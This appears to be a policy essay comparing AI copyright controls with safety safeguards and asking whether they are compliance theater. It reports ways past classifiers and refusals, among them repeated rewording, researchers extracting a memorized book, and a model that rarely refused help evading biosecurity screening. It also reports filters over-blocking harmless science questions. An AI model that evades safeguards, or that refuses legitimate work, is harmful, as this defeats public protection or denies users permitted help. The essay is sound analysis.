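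Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear weapons queries with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In preliminary tests on a few hundred synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of them would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Almost all real questions about nuclear science are innocent, so a rate that high could wrongly block many physics students.

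Outside testers have found that several layers of protection work better than one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the OpenAI model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when its external classifiers were switched off. All the versions with full production safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers had made up for a gap in the refusal training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

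Classifiers and refusals can also block a lot of legitimate work. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to answering 57% in early November. A test at launch therefore doesn't establish how a safeguard will behave a few months later.

A company also has to keep the classifier on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were inactive for 11 months of exchanges with contractors who gave feedback on its models. Turning off a lyrics filter for the same people would have carried little legal risk, because they were not customers reading songs for free. But any of them could in principle misuse dangerous information.

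### Different definitions of success

A copyright filter may still work as intended if it misses a paraphrase, but a safety filter also needs to catch reworded text, because a dangerous instruction is just as useful after someone rewords it, translates it or splits it across several questions.

Copyright owners can also tell a developer exactly what to protect. The *New York Times* can supply six million articles, and GEMA can supply lyrics. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous facts, and publishing one would be dangerous. Anthropic had to test its nuclear classifier on synthetic prompts partly because the government needed to keep some information classified. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed. This secrecy makes sense, but outsiders can't check a safety filter as thoroughly as a publisher can check a copyright filter because of it.

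The acceptable failure rate differs even more. A rate of roughly one verbatim copy per million conversations may help OpenAI in court, but the same rate of misuse could be far too high if even one case caused an epidemic. Attempts at misuse do occur. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

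A determined person can also try repeatedly. If a classifier caught 94.8% of requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 versions of a request would have about a two in three chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can ban an account after a few flagged requests. One answer is also very far from a working weapon. But an average over millions of ordinary users is almost no evidence of how well a safeguard works against the few people it is meant to stop.

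### A model's goals and behavior

Most of these controls limit the information a model stores or outputs, not how it tends to behave. A model with no memorized novels and no information about virology could still deceive its users. Data selection is the main exception, because training text also affects behavior.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human intentions, made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

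The improvement came from adding text, whereas a copyright filter removes it. Removing bad examples has worked less well for changing a model's behavior than for limiting its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers, even after safety training. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

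Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that they still produced some unsafe images when a filter had removed every image it considered unsafe from their training data. Fine-tuning them on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe outputs.

Copyright decisions might unintentionally affect a model's behavior. Novels and news articles contain many stories about AI, and removing them from training data would change the mix of good and bad examples of AI behavior. This could improve or worsen the model's behavior, and the experiments on adding synthetic documents do not measure the effect.

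The table summarizes how far each control built for copyright also works for safety, along with removable weights, which could serve both purposes.

| Control | What carries over | What does not | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The software for removing documents, if a classifier selects them by subject | Lists of owners, websites and licenses; protection when a prompt supplies the information | Moderate for reducing knowledge; mixed for durability; early for behavior |
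| Removable weights | A way to isolate either memorized passages or a dangerous subject | Clean separation of knowledge with both harmful and ordinary uses | Early; tests on models with up to five billion weights |
| Source records | Removing poisoned sources, finding test questions, tracing traits to the model that generated the data | Recognizing poison in the first place | Strong that a few documents can poison the models tested; limited on how much records help |
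| Training methods against memorization | Possibly weaker learning of rare facts under differential privacy | Control over which facts a model learns | Weak; mostly inferred from how the methods work |
| Unlearning | Lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge | Resistance to fine-tuning | Strong that the methods tested are fragile |
| Text-matching filter | Blocking known passages and sequences | Detecting paraphrases and translations | Strong that rewording defeats it |
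| Refusal training and classifiers | Checks at the same points in a chatbot | Rules based on wording or ownership | Moderate; outside tests exist, but published error rates are few |

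## Whether the controls are compliance theater

To show that a control is compliance theater, a critic needs evidence that it lowers the company's legal exposure, that it leaves the problem it supposedly addresses about as bad as before, and that outsiders can't tell it from a control that works. Weak results on safety don't establish this, because a lyrics filter that does nothing for biosecurity may still keep lyrics out of a chatbot's answers.

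Whether a control is theater can depend on which problem the company claims it solves. A filter that reliably stops ChatGPT from printing "Männer" addresses copying in its answers, but not GEMA's complaint that OpenAI's model contains the song. It also matters whether outsiders can test the control. Music publishers can test Anthropic's lyric guardrails by typing in song titles, and Anthropic has agreed to investigate the failures they report, so those guardrails are hard to call theater. A newspaper has no similar way to test a company's promise that it left the paper's articles out of its training data.

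### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how visible procedures come to count as compliance, mainly in employment discrimination. Civil rights law forbids discrimination but leaves employers to work out how to comply, and many responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance inside organizations and later in court, where judges tended to infer from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated. They call this "legal endogeneity", meaning that organizations help to shape the law that regulates them. Edelman developed the theory in *Working Law* (2016).

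Much of this process appears in AI copyright. Fair use is vague, so companies have room to decide what a responsible developer does. After *Bartz*, Ropes & Gray advised developers to install robust output filters. Microsoft requires customers to use filters to qualify for its indemnity, and the EU's code of practice calls for safeguards without specifying how well they have to work.

There is much less evidence that courts accept the mere existence of a filter as proof of compliance. Judge Alsup credited Anthropic for an untested filter, but the plaintiffs had not contested it, and judges normally accept undisputed facts when they rule without a trial. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria relied on a measurement of how little text anyone had extracted from Llama. Edelman's theory is a useful warning about how courts might come to treat filters, but two early rulings don't establish the pattern.

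Courts may also find filters easier to judge than grievance procedures, because discrimination is hard to observe from outside a workplace, while a plaintiff can test a chatbot in an afternoon. Even in employment law, the effect varies. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a review essay, argues that managers' versions of compliance are not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might be effective. A filter plausibly works best when someone with a reason to complain can test it and take the results to a judge.

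### Hidden text and uncheckable disclosures

Researchers have repeatedly recovered text that a company's safeguards were blocking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book once researchers got around its refusals, so the book was still in the weights. These findings support the charge of compliance theater only if a company claims that its safeguards fix memorization itself.

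The charge of compliance theater applies better to disclosures. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey, done for a British government impact assessment, in which 22% of artists said developers had used their work for AI training and 63% were unsure. British law doesn't require developers to publish which works they used. The paper points out that only the companies have the information needed to assess compliance, and that they would have to cooperate in establishing it.

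EU law requires a public summary of training data, but a novelist can't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's to find out whether the company trained on a particular book. These summaries come closest to compliance theater, because publishing one responds to a legal duty but leaves most authors as uncertain as before. It is not yet clear whether vague summaries will protect the companies, since the AI Accountability Lab notes that regulators are investigating them.

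Outsiders may also struggle to check whether a company respects opt-outs. In a lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, the *New York Times* alleges that when it blocked the company's declared crawler, undeclared crawlers posed as Google's Chrome browser. If the allegation is true, the newspaper could have wrongly believed that its block was keeping Perplexity out.

### Do companies avoid measuring memorization?

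A company that measures how much its models memorize creates a record that plaintiffs can demand. If the record shows that the company knew about the copying, it might support a finding of willful infringement, which would raise the maximum damages. Plaintiffs do look for this kind of evidence, and Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in court. Companies therefore have an incentive to avoid testing, but that doesn't prove that any of them acted on it, and no company appears to have said that it dropped a memorization test for legal reasons.

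Meta did become less open about its data. Its 2023 paper on the first Llama models named Books3 as a source. Authors sued the company that July. Less than two weeks later, Meta published its Llama 2 paper, which described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably written most of the second paper before the suit, though it could have anticipated one.

However, Meta continued to publish memorization rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published a year into the lawsuit, reports average rates of 1.13% and 3.91% for the largest model, depending on the length of the text tested. Google also continued to publish memorization results while facing copyright suits. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has a section on memorization and lists seven earlier reports with similar audits, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares memorization across several generations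 of Google's models. These reports are good evidence against a general policy of silence, at least until mid-2025.

The later evidence is thinner. The pretraining section of Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions filtering data to reduce "the risk of recitation" but gives no measurement. Readers can infer little from such a vague sentence about what a company tests internally. Teams may also omit memorization results because space is limited or they have nothing new to report. Even Apertus, a public research project, has no memorization section in the evaluations of its second report.

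Even an accurate memorization rate can be of little use to an author, who needs results for individual works. Meta wrote that Llama 3's rates were roughly on par with those of Llama 2 models of the same size, but Lemley and Cooper note that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized certain famous books much more heavily than Llama 2 70B had. Both statements can be true because Meta averaged over its training data, of which *Harry Potter* is a tiny share. A company could publish the same low average every year while its models memorized more and more of the bestsellers.

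### What the Transparency Index shows

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of an annual assessment by university researchers, used 100 items to score 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and 31% for explaining how they acquired it. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. The researchers suggest that copyright litigation discourages openness about training data.

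That explanation is reasonable, but the overall drop is weak evidence for it. Only nine items stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, and the researchers made several others stricter and added companies such as xAI that scored very low. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gave companies 46% of the points for the resources behind their models, including data and computing power. The 2025 figure works out to 27%, but it comes from a different set of questions.

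The changes at individual companies don't closely follow the lawsuits either. Anthropic, which was defending both *Bartz* and *Concord*, lost five points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Companies were also secretive about computing power, earning 26% of the points, even though disclosing it wouldn't expose them to copyright claims. Competition probably explains much of the secrecy about both data and computing.

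IBM scored 95 and earned every point on training data. Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that companies have a real choice about what to disclose. Disclosure may have been easier for IBM, because it sells mainly to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from.

None of the index's 100 items covers memorization, so it can't show whether companies have stopped measuring it. The index does record whether companies publish evidence that their safeguards work, but this includes safeguards unrelated to copyright. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published such evidence, and none of the 13 companies gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

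### What the controls and lawsuits have achieved

A songwriter benefits when a chatbot stops printing their lyrics, even if the lyrics remain in the model's weights. The experiments on Copilot and GPT-4.1 suggest that safeguards can prevent some copying. How much they help in everyday use is unknown, because companies have not published tests of the same memorized passages with their safeguards on and off.

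The lawsuits have also revealed information that companies would not have volunteered. Experts for the parties have searched OpenAI's training data and ChatGPT logs. As far as is publicly known, no regulator had examined comparable records before the courts ordered OpenAI to hand these over. But the public knows about them mainly through partly redacted briefs, which lawyers wrote to argue for their own side. A case that settles early may reveal much less.

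The staff and tools that developers have for copyright work could plausibly help with safety too. Software for removing a publisher's articles could be adapted to remove dangerous documents, but no developer appears to have documented doing this.

### Who bears the side effects

Lemley and Cooper warn that treating models as copies could expose open-weight developers to greater liability than companies that keep their models private, because every download would make another copy. They see no good policy reason for this difference. Since US statutory damages are per work, not per copy, much of the added risk may fall on the businesses that download and host the model.

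Openness also makes a developer easier to sue. Cooper and colleagues could test Llama's memorization in detail because Meta had published the weights and disclosed that it trained on Books3. They could also test models such as Google's Gemma 2, whose developers had not said whether they used Books3, but an author suing those developers would have more to prove. This gives companies a reason to say less about their data, even if they never hide a memorization result.

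Licensing favors wealthy companies. At the $5,000 per book that HarperCollins offered its authors, licensing as many books as the *Bartz* settlement covered would cost about $2.4 billion, far more than most startups can afford. It is unclear whether this has reduced competition. Smaller developers can use free collections such as the Common Pile instead, though models trained on it were weaker on some tasks.

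Researchers also lose access to data. Books3 went offline in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. Publishers had good reason to want it removed, since it contained pirated books, but it was also useful for studying memorization. Cooper and co-authors, for example, checked Llama's output against the Books3 copy of *Harry Potter*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, but developers also have reason to keep a data recipe from competitors.

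### Protecting people who test models

Researchers who test a production model may have to get around its safeguards, which can violate the company's terms of service. Companies could promise not to sue researchers who do this in good faith, or lawmakers could protect those researchers. The Transparency Index gives companies a point just for disclosing their policy on legal action against such researchers. A company's promise would not stop publishers from suing a researcher who keeps thousands of books to compare with a model's outputs, so legal protection would have to cover that too.

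Even if the law protected outside testers, companies would still have a reason to avoid testing their own models. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using a company's voluntary memorization tests to prove that infringement was willful, while still letting them use the results as evidence of copying. That would encourage testing without hiding the results from authors, but some companies that knowingly ignored a problem would pay less in damages.

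### Independent audits

Open training data makes a detailed audit possible. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested Comma, a model trained on the Common Pile, by prompting it with passages from its training data. When the whole test sequence appeared only once in the data, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts. When it appeared at least ten times, the rate was 48.5%, though that group had only 26 prompts. Developers can use an audit like this to identify repeated texts to remove before training the next model.

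Without the training data, an auditor can still test whether a model has memorized a work but may not learn where the text came from. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorized the same passages of some books, which the models may have learned from quotations outside the books. The auditor would also need to guard against coincidental matches, as good memorization research already does.

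Lemley and Cooper argue that nobody can feasibly test every model on everything in its training data. Testing about 0.1% of Books3 on Llama models took more than a year on a single graphics processor (GPU), or nearly two days per book. Auditing a list of claimed works is much more realistic. Testing a passage every thousand characters, instead of every ten as the researchers did, would take about a hundredth of the computation. At that rate, checking all 482,460 works in the *Bartz* settlement would take roughly 24 GPU-years, which a large company could finish in about nine days on a thousand processors. Larger models would take more computation, and sparse testing could miss a single memorized page.

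Finding independent auditors may be harder than paying for the computing. Cooper writes that a growing share of work in the field comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits. Cooper considers disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest a bare minimum, and is stepping back from new research on copyright and memorization partly because of this situation.

### Legal credit for measured results

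Courts or lawmakers could also reward developers for reducing copying. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of open models for studying memorization, suggests that judges could consider how much a model memorizes. It also discusses safe harbors, legal protections for developers that take specified precautions. A safe harbor for installing a filter could write Edelman's problem into law, because a company could qualify with a filter that barely worked.

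US courts already ignore copying that is *de minimis*, or too trivial to matter. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might apply this rule to a memorized book if guardrails make it very difficult for users to get the text out. No court has done so, and they cite a study finding that *de minimis* arguments usually fail. Their suggestion would at least make an AI company's protection depend on how hard the text is to extract.

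A useful standard would specify the test and the result needed to pass. An auditor could prompt the model for a sample of protected works, using titles, opening lines, and other methods an ordinary user might try. If 3,000 independent requests produced no substantial copying, the auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests was below one in a thousand. The sample would have to stay secret, or the company could block the works in it. The auditor would also have to count near copies, since a company could otherwise pass by changing a word every few lines.

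A good result would justify credit only for the system the auditor tested. A company that replaced its filter would need a new test, and an open-weight developer would have to pass without a filter.
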